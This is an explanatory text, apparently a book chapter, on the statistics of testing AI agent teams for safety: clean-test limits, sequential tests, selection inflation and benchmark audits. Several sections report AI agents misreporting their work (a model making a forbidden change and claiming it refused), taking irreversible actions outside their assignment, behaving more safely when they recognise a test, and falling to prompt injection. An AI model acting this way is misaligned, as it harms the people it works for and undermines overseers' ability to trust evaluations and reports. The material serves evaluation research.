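If all the parties have the same role, such as three companies bidding for the same goods under the same rules, it doesn't matter which party uses which agent. With p parties and k agents, there are then C(p + k − 1, p) different combinations, which is 35 instead of 125 for three parties and five agents. The table has 75 distinct entries, and each combination needs about 1,602 runs, for a total of about 56,000. Tuyls and colleagues give the example of six players with three strategies, where symmetry reduces 729 combinations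 to 28. This shortcut doesn't work for a buyer, a seller and a shipping company, because they have different roles.

Evaluators can also save runs by no longer testing a combination once its result is clear. *Learning Equilibria of Simulation-Based Games* (Areyan Viqueria, Cousins and colleagues, 2019) studies games whose payoffs can be learned only by running a simulator. After each stage of sampling, its method drops the payoffs it has already estimated well enough to find the equilibria and uses the remaining runs on the others. In the paper's experiments, the method could reach the same or better error rates with far less data than sampling every combination equally. However, it can use up its allotted runs before reaching the required precision.

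The same idea works for a limit on failures. Suppose the company wants to know which combinations have a failure rate below 20%, and plans to check the results up to ten times. Each check is another chance to be wrong, so the company divides the 5% error probability by ten. This raises the requirement for the hardest combinations from 1,924 runs to 2,384. But after 300 runs, every estimate is within about 14 points of the true rate, so combinations with observed failure rates of 2% or 60% need no further testing. If 94 of the 125 combinations stop there and the other 31 continue to 2,384, the total is about 102,000 runs instead of 240,500.

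Neither shortcut extends the results beyond the agents in the table. Even 240,500 runs provide no evidence about how a seller with a sixth agent would behave.

### Co-players that adapt after the test

A co-player can learn during a run and still be part of an ordinary sample. The selectors in Mammadli and colleagues' experiments learned from round to round, but each started afresh and used a fixed learning method. A tester can repeat such runs and add co-players that use other learning methods to the sample.

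Sellers can also adapt after the company starts using its agents, which can make the test result out of date. Suppose the agents never check the seller on invoices below $1,000. In the test, 1% of the sellers commit fraud with small invoices and all of them succeed, so the failure rate is 1%. After a few months, sellers discover the gap and 30% of them exploit it. The failure rate is now at least 30%, although the agents haven't changed and the test was accurate when the company ran it.

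No fixed sample of sellers could have represented this change, because the new behaviour is a response to the agents. Adding more sellers to the original test would only have made the 1% estimate more precise.

The company can look for such weaknesses in advance by training a co-player against its finished agents. Leibo and colleagues used a similar technique in Melting Pot to estimate the highest possible scores. They trained "exploiters" on a single test scenario, for up to a billion steps, to do well against its particular co-players. If a trained seller finds a way to cause unsafe deals, the company has a reproducible failure and knows that at least one seller can reach that failure rate.

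If the trained seller finds nothing, the company has learned much less, because the training algorithm may have missed a weakness. Agapiou and colleagues report that in five test scenarios of a game based on rock-paper-scissors, exploiters trained with one algorithm did no better than random players. Exploiters trained with a different algorithm then achieved strong results against the same co-players.

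## What a test without failures shows

A test is clean if it produces no failures, as when a trained seller finds no weakness or the agents complete 20 chair orders without an unsafe deal. A clean test sets only an upper limit on the failure rate, and that limit falls as the number of independent runs grows.

### The rule of three

If the agents fail with probability p in each run, the probability that n independent runs all end safely is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the failure rate at which a clean test would have a probability of only 5%:

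(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and the equation becomes np ≈ −ln(0.05) ≈ 3. The upper limit after n clean runs is therefore about 3/n, a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three. For 100 runs it gives 3%, close to the exact limit of 2.95%, but for 5 runs it gives 60%, well above the exact limit of 45.1%.

| Failure rate to exclude | Clean runs at 95% confidence | Clean runs at 99% confidence |
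|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 |

If the agents handle 10,000 orders a day, a 1% limit still allows 100 unsafe deals a day. Showing that they sign no more than one unsafe deal a day on average takes 29,956 runs without a failure, or about three days of normal business.

A single failure raises the number of runs needed for the 1% limit from 299 to 473. *CORE-RL* (2026), a method for testing the reliability of trained control policies, gives a proportionally similar increase for a 5% limit at 90% confidence, from 45 runs to 77.

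In the classic example, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated in 2016 how far self-driving cars would have to drive without a fatality to show, at 95% confidence, that they are no deadlier than human drivers. The rate for human drivers in the United States was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so the rule of three gives about 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. If the manufacturer changed the software in the meantime, it would have to argue that the earlier miles still counted.

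### Ten kinds of failure

The purchasing agents could also leak confidential prices, pay an invoice twice or delete a contract. Suppose the company wants to rule out a 1% rate for each of ten kinds of failure.

If a team can check every run for all ten kinds of failure, 299 runs are enough to test for all of them. If none occur, the combined rate is below 1% at 95% confidence, so each separate rate is too. But some failures can occur only in certain scenarios. For example, the agents can't pay an invoice twice in a test that ends when they sign the contract. Ten separate tests of 299 runs take 2,990 runs, and they support the claim that all ten rates are below 1% only if no failures occur in any of the tests.

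If some tests are clean and others are not, the company may want to report the clean ones. This adds a risk of error, because each of the ten tests could come out clean by luck. If the true failure rate were 1% in all ten, the chance that at least one came out clean would be about 40%. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, propose two corrections for testing several capabilities at once. The simpler one, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error by the number of tests. For ten tests, this lowers it from 5% to 0.5% for each kind of failure, so each test needs 528 clean runs, or 5,280 in total.

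Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also applied their methods to published evaluations that had reported that a dangerous capability was absent. Several widely cited evaluations were too small to support the limits that their policy claims implied.

### Adding runs after a failure

A company that plans 299 runs with no failures allowed, and then sees one, may be tempted to extend the test to 473 runs, where one failure is allowed. Either rule on its own would pass a system with a 1% failure rate no more than 5% of the time. Used one after the other, they would pass it 7.6% of the time, because the system gets a second chance. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025), which compares methods for controlling robots, warns that adding trials to a fixed-size test in this way undermines its statistical guarantee.

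A sequential test allows the tester to check the result after every run. Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, uses a rule that keeps a running score. To exclude a failure rate of 1% when the company hopes for 0.1%, the rule works as follows:

1. Each safe run adds ln(0.999/0.99), or about 0.009, to the score.
2. Each failure subtracts ln(0.01/0.001), or about 2.3.
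3. The system passes when the score reaches ln(20), or about 3.

A system that fails in 1% of runs or more has at most a 5% chance of ever passing, however long the test continues. Allowing the test to continue this way raises the number of runs needed to pass from 299 to 332 with no failures, and from 473 to 587 with one failure.

The sequential test is shorter on average for a system that is safe but not perfect. If the true failure rate is 0.1%, a fixed test of 299 runs that allows no failures would reject the system about a quarter of the time. A fixed test that passes it 97% of the time takes 628 runs and allows two failures. The sequential test eventually passes it, after about 445 runs on average. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report average savings of up to 40% for their sequential test when the capability is absent.

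### When a clean result is strong evidence

The upper limit doesn't tell the company how likely it is that its agents are safe. For that, Kaur compares two hypotheses, such as a failure rate of 1% and a failure rate of 0.5%. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the test result under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the second. For n clean runs it is

Λ = [(1 − 0.01)/(1 − 0.005)]ⁿ

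The new odds of the higher rate are the earlier odds multiplied by Λ, which is about 0.22 after 299 runs without a failure. If the company considered the two rates equally likely before the test, it should now give the higher one a probability of about 18%. This is more than 5%, despite the test's 95% confidence level, because a system with a 0.5% failure rate would also usually fail at least once in 299 runs.

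The table shows how many clean runs Kaur's formula requires to reduce the odds that a system has a given failure rate rather than half that rate.

| Higher failure rate | Odds fall by a factor of 2 | By a factor of 10 | By a factor of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 0.1% | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 0.001% | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

The reduction needed before release depends on how harmful each mistake would be. If releasing an unsafe system is 100 times as harmful as delaying a safe one, and the two hypotheses start out equally likely, the odds of the higher rate should fall by a factor of 100.

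For rare failures, no practical test may be large enough. If the limit is 100,000 runs, even a test without failures can't halve the odds that a system has a given failure rate when that rate is below about 1 in 72,000. This threshold depends on the alternative being compared, and would fall to about 1 in 144,000 if the alternative were a system that never fails. Kaur concludes that evaluators should stop asking for larger benchmarks for such rare failures and rely on other kinds of evidence.

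Kaur also finds that when failures are common enough, a clean test is stronger evidence than a test with one failure. With 520 runs and possible failure rates of 1% and 0.5%, a clean test is 1.4 times as strong, measured in bits. Both results favour the lower rate, because a system with a 1% failure rate would fail about five times in 520 runs. For rates below about 0.13%, one failure is the stronger evidence, and it favours the higher rate.

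### Tests that separate safe from unsafe systems

Besides running more tests, the company could strengthen a clean result by hiring an expert to search for a weakness. In Kaur's notation, q₁ is the probability that the search produces a failure in an unsafe system, and q₀ is the same probability for an acceptably safe one. The likelihood ratio of one clean search is (1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀).

If an expert's search has a 90% chance of finding a failure in an unsafe system (q₁) and a 10% chance in a safe one (q₀), one clean search reduces the odds that the system is unsafe by a factor of nine. Kaur calculates that the same reduction would take about 4,400 clean results from ordinary test prompts if an unsafe system fails on 0.1% of them and a safe one on 0.05%. But if the expert can make almost any system fail, so that q₀ is 85%, five clean searches provide less evidence than one does when q₀ is 10%.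 A high attack success rate therefore doesn't show that an attack is a good test. Kaur chose these probabilities as illustrations, not as estimates for real methods.

To measure q₁, the tester needs a positive control, which is a system with a known weakness. The purchasing company could turn off the fraud check in a copy of its agents and see how often the expert finds the problem. Like a run, each search counts as one observation, however many messages it contains. If experts succeed in 9 of 10 independent searches, the 95% interval for q₁ is about 60% to 98%. At the lower end, a clean search reduces the odds by a factor of about two instead of nine.

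### Damage that a single run misses

In *No Task Fails Every Time*, Khurdi (2026) measured how often a single clean run misses a real problem. Khurdi tested nine language models on 20 office tasks in simulated customer-service and IT systems, repeating most model-task combinations 8 to 32 times, for a total of 2,128 runs. Khurdi defined damage as an irreversible change outside the agent's assignment and used software to detect it by comparing the database before and after each run.

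In one task, an agent had to stop and wait for a board's approval before changing a system. Models from all six families tested caused damage in this task at least once. Llama-3.3-70b did so in 12 of 16 runs and Claude Opus 4.6 in 5 of 32. No model caused damage in every run of any task, so a single run could have missed the problem.

During development of the test, 13 combinations of model and task produced damage. On average, a single run of one of these combinations would miss the damage 80% of the time. For the three models that Khurdi held back until the final test, the figure was 57.5%, but it comes from only five combinations. Khurdi had set a minimum of eight in advance, so Khurdi doesn't treat this result as confirmation. The 80% figure also has a weakness, because Khurdi developed the tasks using the same models that produced it.

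The 80% may be too low. Khurdi could count a combination only if damage occurred at least once, and a combination that causes damage in 5% of runs would cause none in eight runs about two-thirds of the time. But an audit that runs every task once has several chances to find a problem. If a model causes damage in seven tasks, each in 20% of runs, running each task once would reveal at least one case 79% of the time.

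Khurdi's data support the claim that one run per task is too few, but not the broader conclusion that testing tasks before deployment can't certify an agent. Opus 4.6 caused damage in about 16% of its runs of the approval task, so 18 runs would reduce the chance of missing the problem to below 5%. Khurdi designed the tasks to produce damage in some runs but not all, so the results don't show how common this pattern is in ordinary office work.

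### From agent rates to a system rate

Khurdi's agents worked alone. To estimate the failure rate of a team, a tester might combine the rates of its members. If 20 agents each fail in 0.1% of runs, independently of one another, the probability that at least one fails is

1 − (1 − 0.001)²⁰ ≈ 0.0198

or about 2%. This calculation is correct only if the agents fail independently and at the same rate in the team as alone.

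Agents that share a model may fail on the same inputs. If 20 agents each have a 0.1% failure rate, the probability that at least one fails can't exceed 2%. If all 20 always failed together, that probability would be 0.1%, although each failure would involve the whole team.

Sharing a model makes failures more likely when agents are supposed to catch one another's mistakes. Suppose an unsafe deal goes through only if both the negotiating agent and the budget agent accept a forged approval, and each accepts 5% of forgeries. If their errors are independent, 0.25% of forgeries succeed. If both agents use the same model and accept the same forgeries, 5% succeed, which is 20 times as many. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) gives a general example in which one hidden cause decides whether every attempt succeeds. Two steps that each succeed with probability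 r then both succeed with probability r, instead of the r² expected if they were independent.

Interaction can also raise or lower each agent's own failure rate, because agents can mislead or correct one another.

Testing the whole system avoids these assumptions and includes the interactions between agents. Supporting a 2% limit takes 149 clean runs of the 20-agent system. If the agents were known to be independent, 149 clean runs of each agent alone would support the same limit, but would require just as many agent runs in total.

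Teams can also learn more from partial successes. Evaluators sometimes divide a dangerous task into steps and start an agent at each one, because it would rarely complete the whole task unaided. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues consider a four-step task in which the agent made ten tries at each step and never succeeded. They calculate, at 97.5% confidence, how many tries the agent could make in use before its probability of completing the task might exceed 1%. The limit is 169 tries if every failure sends the agent back to the start, but only 10 if the agent keeps the steps it has completed.

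If each step succeeds in 1% of tries, the chance of completing the task in 100 tries is about one in a million when failures erase all progress, and 1.8% when they erase none. Agents that share notes are closer to the second case, because one can continue where another stopped. The agents that attacked Hugging Face shared discoveries this way. The calculation assumes that no step is easier in use than in the test, and the test can't show whether that is true.

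### Judges that miss failures

A test can also look clean because the judge missed failures. If the true failure rate is p and the judge detects a share s of failures, the recorded rate is s × p, and the upper limit on p rises from about 3/n to about 3/(s × n).

In 12 of 16 runs of the approval task, Llama-3.3-70b made the forbidden change and then reported that it had refused. A judge that read only the transcript would have scored all 12 as safe. Khurdi had expected this behaviour to be widespread, but it occurred in only one of the 16 damaging runs by two of the held-out models, GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V3.2.

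The task's original scoring software checked whether the agent had reopened an incident and left the status of the planned change alone, but not whether the agent had altered other records. It therefore scored 19 of the 39 damaging runs in Khurdi's main results for this task as successes. At that detection rate, 299 clean runs would support a limit of about 2% instead of 1%. For the three held-out models, the software missed 18 of 20 damaging runs, which would raise the limit to about 10%. The tester can estimate the detection rate, s, only by comparing the judge with a more reliable record, as Khurdi did with the database.

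### Systems that recognise a test

A system that recognises a test and behaves more safely during it weakens the evidence in the same way as a judge that misses failures. If the purchasing agents recognise 90% of the test runs and never fail in those, only about 30 of 299 clean runs show how they behave in normal use, and the upper limit on their failure rate in use again rises to about 10%. If they recognise every test run, the result sets no limit on that rate.

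A positive control may not reveal this problem. Kaur notes that if the control fails openly but the system under test behaves differently when it detects an evaluation, the tester will overestimate q₁ and give the clean result too much weight. Singh proves that no test, however large, can rule out an attacker who waits until a system is certified before interfering with it.

### Attackers who search for the worst case

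The rule of three gives an upper bound on the average failure rate over the inputs tested, but an attacker looks for the inputs that work best. Suppose 299 randomly chosen seller messages cause no failure, so the company concludes that fewer than 1% of such messages would cause one. If the true share is just under 1%, a dishonest seller who sends 299 messages of the same kind has about a 95% chance of causing at least one failure. An attacker who learns from each reply may need far fewer messages.

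As with the trained seller, when the company's own experts search for a weakness and find none, they may simply have missed it. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that evaluations can't set upper limits on what a system is capable of, because no principled method can tell whether the tester has drawn out its full ability. Later training, better tools or new ways of using the same model may produce a success where earlier attempts failed. A test without failures can still support an upper bound on the failure rate under fixed conditions, which is a weaker claim than a limit on capability.

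### Forecasting rare failures

Several research groups have tried to estimate rare failure rates without waiting for failures to occur. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, note that a query can have a small chance of producing a harmful answer even if it produced none in the test. They estimate this chance for each query in a small test, often directly from the probabilities the model assigns to words. They then fit a line to the ten highest values to show how quickly the highest values grow as the number of queries increases. Extending the line gives a forecast for a much larger number of queries.

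Jones and colleagues used 900 queries seeking dangerous chemical and biological information to forecast how likely the riskiest of 90,000 such queries was to succeed. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability in 86% of cases. Across all their test sizes for this measure, 34% of forecasts were too low, which is the more dangerous error. When they used 1,000 queries to forecast the chance that at least one answer would contain a specified harmful text, the forecasts were off by a factor of about 20 on average.

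These forecasts assume that real queries resemble the test queries and that attackers don't adapt. Jones and colleagues also tested them only on query sets up to 1,000 times larger than the original. Applying the method to a team of agents would take a lot of computation, because a tester can't read the probability of an unsafe deal directly from a model's word probabilities. Estimating it by running each of 1,000 scenarios 100 times would take 100,000 runs.

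A second approach, importance sampling, makes failures more common and then corrects for the change. Suppose a model gives harmful answers once in a million attempts, and the tester alters a copy to give them in 10% of attempts. If the alteration makes every harmful answer 100,000 times as likely, each one counts as 1/100,000 of a failure. A thousand answers from the altered copy would contain about 100 harmful ones, which gives an estimated rate of 100 × (1/100,000)/1,000, or one in a million.

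In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) create the altered copy by changing the model's internal activity as it writes. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) instead train a copy whose weights differ slightly from the original's. For events with probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion, their method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, with training included. For one model, they needed only 128 answers per estimate after training the copy. For events rarer than one in ten million, on average 95% of these estimates were within a factor of about 16 of the true value.

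A result like this could move Kaur's boundary, but so far it covers only simple cases. Yang and colleagues tested two small models, with 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters, on outputs of up to 50 tokens. Most of the events were the appearance of a particular token, chosen because its true probability is easy to check. The method can also miss an entire type of failure. If the altered copy never produces that type, the estimate will be too low and the sample won't reveal the error.

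In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample from the original model instead of training an altered copy. They repeatedly shift sampling effort towards unfinished answers that seem more likely to end in the rare event. They report that this is more efficient and reliable than ordinary sampling on safety-related tasks, with both small and large models.

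The best method is still unsettled. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) finds that the ranking of methods depends on how heavily the comparison penalises each type of error. A company deciding whether to release its agents would probably care more about underestimates than overestimates.

Importance sampling becomes harder as outputs grow longer, because the correction multiplies a ratio for every token and small differences accumulate. The purchasing agents can together produce thousands of tokens in a run, while outputs in the experiments by Yang and colleagues had at most 50. The company would also need the original model's probability for each token, which the model's supplier may not provide.

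## How small and selected test sets inflate results

The intervals and limits so far assume that the company reports whatever its test produces. If it runs several tests and reports the best one, or keeps changing the agents until they pass, the reported result will usually be better than the system's true performance. Selection inflation is the amount by which a result exceeds the true value because someone chose it for being good. Ordinary sampling error makes some results too high and others too low, but selection inflation always favours the system.

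### Picking the best of ten configurations

Suppose the company builds ten configurations of its purchasing agents, with different prompts and divisions of work, and each truly handles 80% of orders safely. The company runs each configuration once on 50 scenarios and reports the best score. Each score varies around 80% with a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2/50), or 5.7 percentage points.

The best score is the largest of these ten values. If k independent values follow a standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1), the probability that all of them are below x is Φ(x)ᵏ, where Φ(x) is the probability for a single value. Differentiating this gives the distribution of the largest value, whose average is

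E = ∫ x × k × φ(x) × Φ(x)^(k−1) dx

where φ is the height of the bell curve. For k = 10, E is 1.54, so the expected best score is 80% + 1.54 × 5.7 points, or 88.7%. With 500 scenarios, the standard deviation is 1.8 points and the expected best score is 82.8%.

| Configurations tried | E | Expected best score, 50 scenarios | Expected best score, 500 scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 83.2% | 81.0% |
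| 10 | 1.54 | 88.7% | 82.8% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 94.2% | 84.5% |

The normal approximation slightly overstates the best score in small tests. An exact calculation for 50 scenarios gives 88.3% for ten configurations and 92.8% for 100. Testing all the configurations on the same scenarios also reduces the inflation, because hard scenarios lower every score. If the scores correlate at 0.5, the inflation for ten configurations falls from 8.7 points to 6.2.

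The simplest remedy is to test the winner again on 50 fresh scenarios, where its expected score is 80%. This adds 10% to the number of runs, but someone has to write the scenarios, and the new score still has a standard error of 5.7 points. The company could instead correct for the number of attempts. With the Bonferroni correction for ten configurations, each one needs 104 clean runs instead of 59 to support a 5% limit on its failure rate.

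### Measured inflation on leaderboards

In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated how much luck inflates the top score on 14 public benchmarks. They repeatedly drew random samples of each benchmark's tasks, ranked the models on each sample, and measured how far the winner's score on the sample exceeded its score on the full set. They then scaled the result to the size of the full benchmark.

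| Benchmark | Tasks | Models | Top score | Estimated inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench, instruction following | 50 | 81 | 86.8% | 3.9 points |
| Tau2 Airline | 50 | 7 | 69.0% | 3.1 points |
| Tau2 Retail | 114 | 7 | 84.2% | 2.2 points |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 173 | 79.2% | 0.9 points |
| Tau2 Telecom | 114 | 7 | 98.3% | 0.2 points |
| WildBench | 988 | 63 | 79.8% | 0.1 points |

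Inflation was small, at 1 point or less, on half of the benchmarks. It depends on how close the top models' scores are as well as on the number of tasks. When the best model leads by a wide margin, luck has little influence on which model wins. Tau2 Retail and Tau2 Telecom have the same numbers of tasks and models, but five models were close together at the top of Retail, while one was clearly ahead in Telecom.

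Even a small inflation matters when it exceeds the claimed improvement. The top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of these increases were smaller than the estimated inflation of 0.9 points.

To check their method, Xu and colleagues chose the leader on a random half of the tasks and scored it again on the other half. They repeated this 200 times per benchmark. The two scores differed by 2.4 points on average, and the correction reduced the difference to 0.7. Inflation is larger in this check than on the full benchmarks partly because each half has fewer tasks. They calculate that halving the inflation takes about four times as many tasks. The correction accounts only for luck in the choice of tasks, not for tuning or unreported attempts.

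*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) examines unreported tests on Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks models by asking people which of two answers they prefer. The site let some companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best. Meta tested at least 27 private versions between January and March 2025, before it released Llama 4.

The researchers measured the benefit by submitting two identical copies of one model under different names. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. The gap between the identical copies is well within their margins of error, so a company could gain places just by submitting a model twice.

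The study's simulations are less useful as a measure of inflation. In one place the text gives a gain of about 100 points for 10 private versions, but in another it gives about 50 points for 20 versions. The simulated versions also differed in true quality, so part of any gain came from finding a better model.

### Reporting only significant differences

Selection can also happen after a single comparison, if the company publishes a difference only when it is statistically significant. If the new version of the purchasing agents lowers the true failure rate from 8% to 4%, the true gap is 4 points. With 100 runs of each version, the observed gap has a standard error of 3.3 points and must exceed about 6.6 points to be significant. Every significant result therefore overstates the true gap by more than half.

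The average significant gap follows from the part of the bell curve above the threshold:

4 + 3.35 × φ(0.765)/[1 − Φ(0.765)] ≈ 8.5 points

The true gap is 0.765 standard errors from the threshold. A reader who sees only the published results would conclude that the new version prevents twice as many unsafe deals as it does. With 550 runs of each version, power is 80% and the average significant gap is about 4.5 points.

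The remedy is to publish the estimate and its interval whether or not the result is significant. Pre-registration lets others check that this was done. Before collecting data, the tester records the hypothesis, the number of runs, the rules for excluding runs and the planned analysis somewhere that dates the record independently. Writing the record takes little time. The larger burden is that the tester can no longer change the analysis freely and has to collect new data to confirm anything unexpected.

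A correlation found in a few models can disappear when more are tested. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested language models on several agent-safety benchmarks, including AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, and R-Judge, which asks a model to find unsafe behaviour in records of agents' work. Among the first seven models, those that were better at recognising harmless records on R-Judge tended to be less safe on AgentHarm (rank correlation −0.64), but among 18 models the correlation was +0.02.

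The early correlation looked like a trade-off worth reporting, although it fell short of the roughly 0.79 needed for statistical significance with seven models. When Wang and colleagues drew random groups of seven from the 18 models, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. They wrote down their hypotheses before each stage but call the work exploratory rather than preregistered, because their notes had no independent timestamp and they planned later stages after seeing earlier results.

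### Tuning on the test scenarios

Engineers who tune a system can make hundreds of attempts, compared with ten when they pick from ten finished configurations, and each change can respond to a particular failure. Suppose the agents fail in ten of the 50 scenarios, and the engineers add one instruction for each failure, such as never accepting a discount from a certain kind of seller or always asking the budget agent about a certain kind of delivery fee. The score rises to 100%. If none of these instructions applies to new orders, the agents still handle only 80% of them safely.

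No formula can correct the 100% result, because the inflation depends on how narrowly the fixes fit the scenarios. In a multi-agent system, engineers can fit more than the prompt, since they can also change the agents' roles, the order in which they speak, who sees which messages and when a discussion stops.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* measured how training on different amounts of data from Chatbot Arena affected models' scores. A moderate amount raised the score on ArenaHard, a test with similar questions, by 112% in relative terms but gave limited benefits on other tasks. Some of that gain may be real skill at answering the questions Arena users ask, but it is not evidence of a general improvement.

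The company can avoid this inflation by tuning on one set of scenarios and scoring the finished system on another. If it has 100 scenarios and keeps half for the final test, the standard error of the score rises from 4.0 to 5.7 points. It should divide the scenarios by template, so that an order for chairs doesn't end up in the tuning set and a nearly identical order for desks in the test set. It should also hold back some co-players for the final test.

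A held-out set loses its value with use. Once the engineers read the failed scenarios and fix the failures, the set has become part of the tuning set, and the company needs a new one. Showing the engineers only the overall score slows this down but doesn't prevent it. If they submit ten versions and keep the best, its score on 50 scenarios can be inflated by up to about 9 points when their changes have no real effect.

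### Crashed and stalled runs

Testers often discard runs that crash, time out or produce output that the scoring software can't read. Suppose 80 of the company's 100 runs finish and 20 stall, and four of the finished runs end in an unsafe deal. Discarding the stalled runs gives a failure rate of 4/80, or 5%. If all 20 stalled runs were failures, the rate would be 24/100, or 24%.

Some of these runs fail for reasons unrelated to the agents, such as a server losing power. But in a multi-agent system, a stall may be the failure the test is meant to detect. The negotiating agent and the budget agent may each wait for the other, or keep correcting each other until time runs out. A run can also crash after the agents have signed the contract, so excluding it from the results leaves out a deal that binds the company.

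The InjecAgent benchmark tests whether agents obey instructions hidden in the data they read. Its official score excludes invalid outputs, and the share of valid outputs ranged from 38.7% to 100% among 22 models. Wang and colleagues calculated exact bounds on the scores by counting every invalid output first as a successful attack and then as a safe result.

| Model | Valid outputs | Safe among valid outputs | Safe if invalid outputs are failures | Safe if invalid outputs are safe |
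|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 116 of 300 | 31.9% | 12.3% | 73.7% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 248 of 300 | 94.0% | 77.7% | 95.0% |
| o3-mini | 300 of 300 | 87.3% | 87.3% | 87.3% |

On InjecAgent, GPT-4.1-nano scores higher than o3-mini if invalid outputs are excluded and lower if they count as failures. The exclusions weren't random, because models that did worse on general knowledge tests tended to produce fewer valid outputs. Still, the study reached the same qualitative conclusions about how InjecAgent scores relate to other measures under both scoring methods.

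Missing results for a whole model can matter more. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between safety on AgentHarm and safety on a separate test of disguised harmful requests, with an interval of 0.17 to 0.97. Two models had no usable AgentHarm result. When they gave both models a high safety score of 0.90, the interval widened to −0.22 to 0.90, so they could no longer rule out a correlation of zero.

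Counting every stalled run as safe is no better than discarding it. *Render Before Reading* (2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do tasks such as banking and travel booking while an attacker's instructions appear in the data they read. No attack succeeded under the default instructions, but transcripts showed that the agent often put off financial actions when the request lacked detail. The researchers then told the agent to act without asking for clarification, so that inaction would not be counted as resistance. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) attributes one model's relatively low attack success rate of 30.9% to the model's limited context, which caused it to miss the attacker's text.

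The company should therefore report every run it started, in separate categories for safe, unsafe and unfinished, and give the failure rate with unfinished runs counted first as safe and then as unsafe. In the example, the range is 4% to 24%. To narrow it, someone has to read the 20 stalled runs and decide what happened. The company can still discard runs under a rule that it sets in advance and bases on something outside the agents' control, such as a recorded power failure.

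### Attacks older than the defence

Engineers who build a defence usually know the published attacks and keep the design that stops them. Testing the defence on those attacks has the same fault as tuning it on the test scenarios. The test shows that the defence works against the attacks it was built for, but a real attacker can study the defence and try a different attack.

Newly generated attacks can succeed where an older one fails completely. In *AutoDojo* (2026), a defence reduced the success rate of a fixed attack on a recent model to 0.0%, but new attacks on the same defended model succeeded in 8.2% of cases.

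Attack success depends on the attacker's goal as well as the method. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) compared AgentDojo's fixed set of goals with newly chosen goals that lie closer to the user's own task. Single attempts against seven recent models succeeded in 0% to 2.2% of cases with the fixed goals and 3.4% to 16.4% with the new ones. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 had similar rates on the fixed goals (0.8% and 0.7%) but very different rates on the new ones (13.7% and 3.4%). The new goals may be easier to reach, so the gap can't be attributed to the age of the fixed goals alone. Still, the results show that a low success rate on a familiar set of goals is weak evidence of a low rate on others.

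Public competitions are one source of fresh attacks. In the competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), 0.5% of about 12,000 attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded, the lowest rate of any model. But participants still caused 13 of the 37 harmful behaviours at least once. The 0.5% rate supports a claim about the average attempt, but any claim that the model resists a given kind of attack must also account for those 13 behaviours.

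The remedy is to finish the defence first and then have people who can study it write new attacks. This takes a lot of expert time, and it has to be repeated for every new version of the defence, because once the engineers have seen the attacks and fixed the weaknesses, those attacks are no longer a fair test.

### Two audits of agent-safety benchmarks

A developer can also choose which benchmark to report. Two audits from 2026 tested whether the choice makes a difference.

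In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang and colleagues ran R-Judge, InjecAgent and AgentHarm once on each of 18 models. The rankings differed widely between benchmarks. Llama-3.1-8B was the safest model on AgentHarm, with a score of 0.89 out of 1, but second from last on InjecAgent, with 0.32. On R-Judge, it recognised only 4% of the harmless records as harmless, the lowest share of any model. Its AgentHarm score may partly reflect a lack of ability rather than caution, because AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe.

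Larger versions of these benchmarks would probably not agree more closely. When Wang and colleagues split each benchmark's items in half, the two halves ranked the models almost identically. The benchmarks disagree because they measure different behaviour, so none of them alone measures "agent safety" as a whole. A developer who runs all three and reports only the most flattering score is reporting a selected result, even if each score is accurate.

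The same audit found a weakness in R-Judge's main score, F1, which combines two quantities. Precision is the share of "unsafe" answers that are correct, and recall is the share of unsafe records that the model finds. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall/(precision + recall). Of the 571 records, 52.7% are unsafe. A program that answers "unsafe" every time has a precision of 0.527 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is

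2 × 0.527/(1 + 0.527) ≈ 0.690

Labelling every record unsafe earns a higher F1 score than five of the 21 models with valid results, although all five could tell safe from unsafe records to some extent. It scores only 0.012 below o3-mini, which recognised 97% of the safe records. F1 gives no direct credit for recognising a safe record. Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on safe and unsafe records, gives the constant answer 0.5, the same as guessing. Testers could score a constant answer on every benchmark before comparing models, which takes almost no effort.

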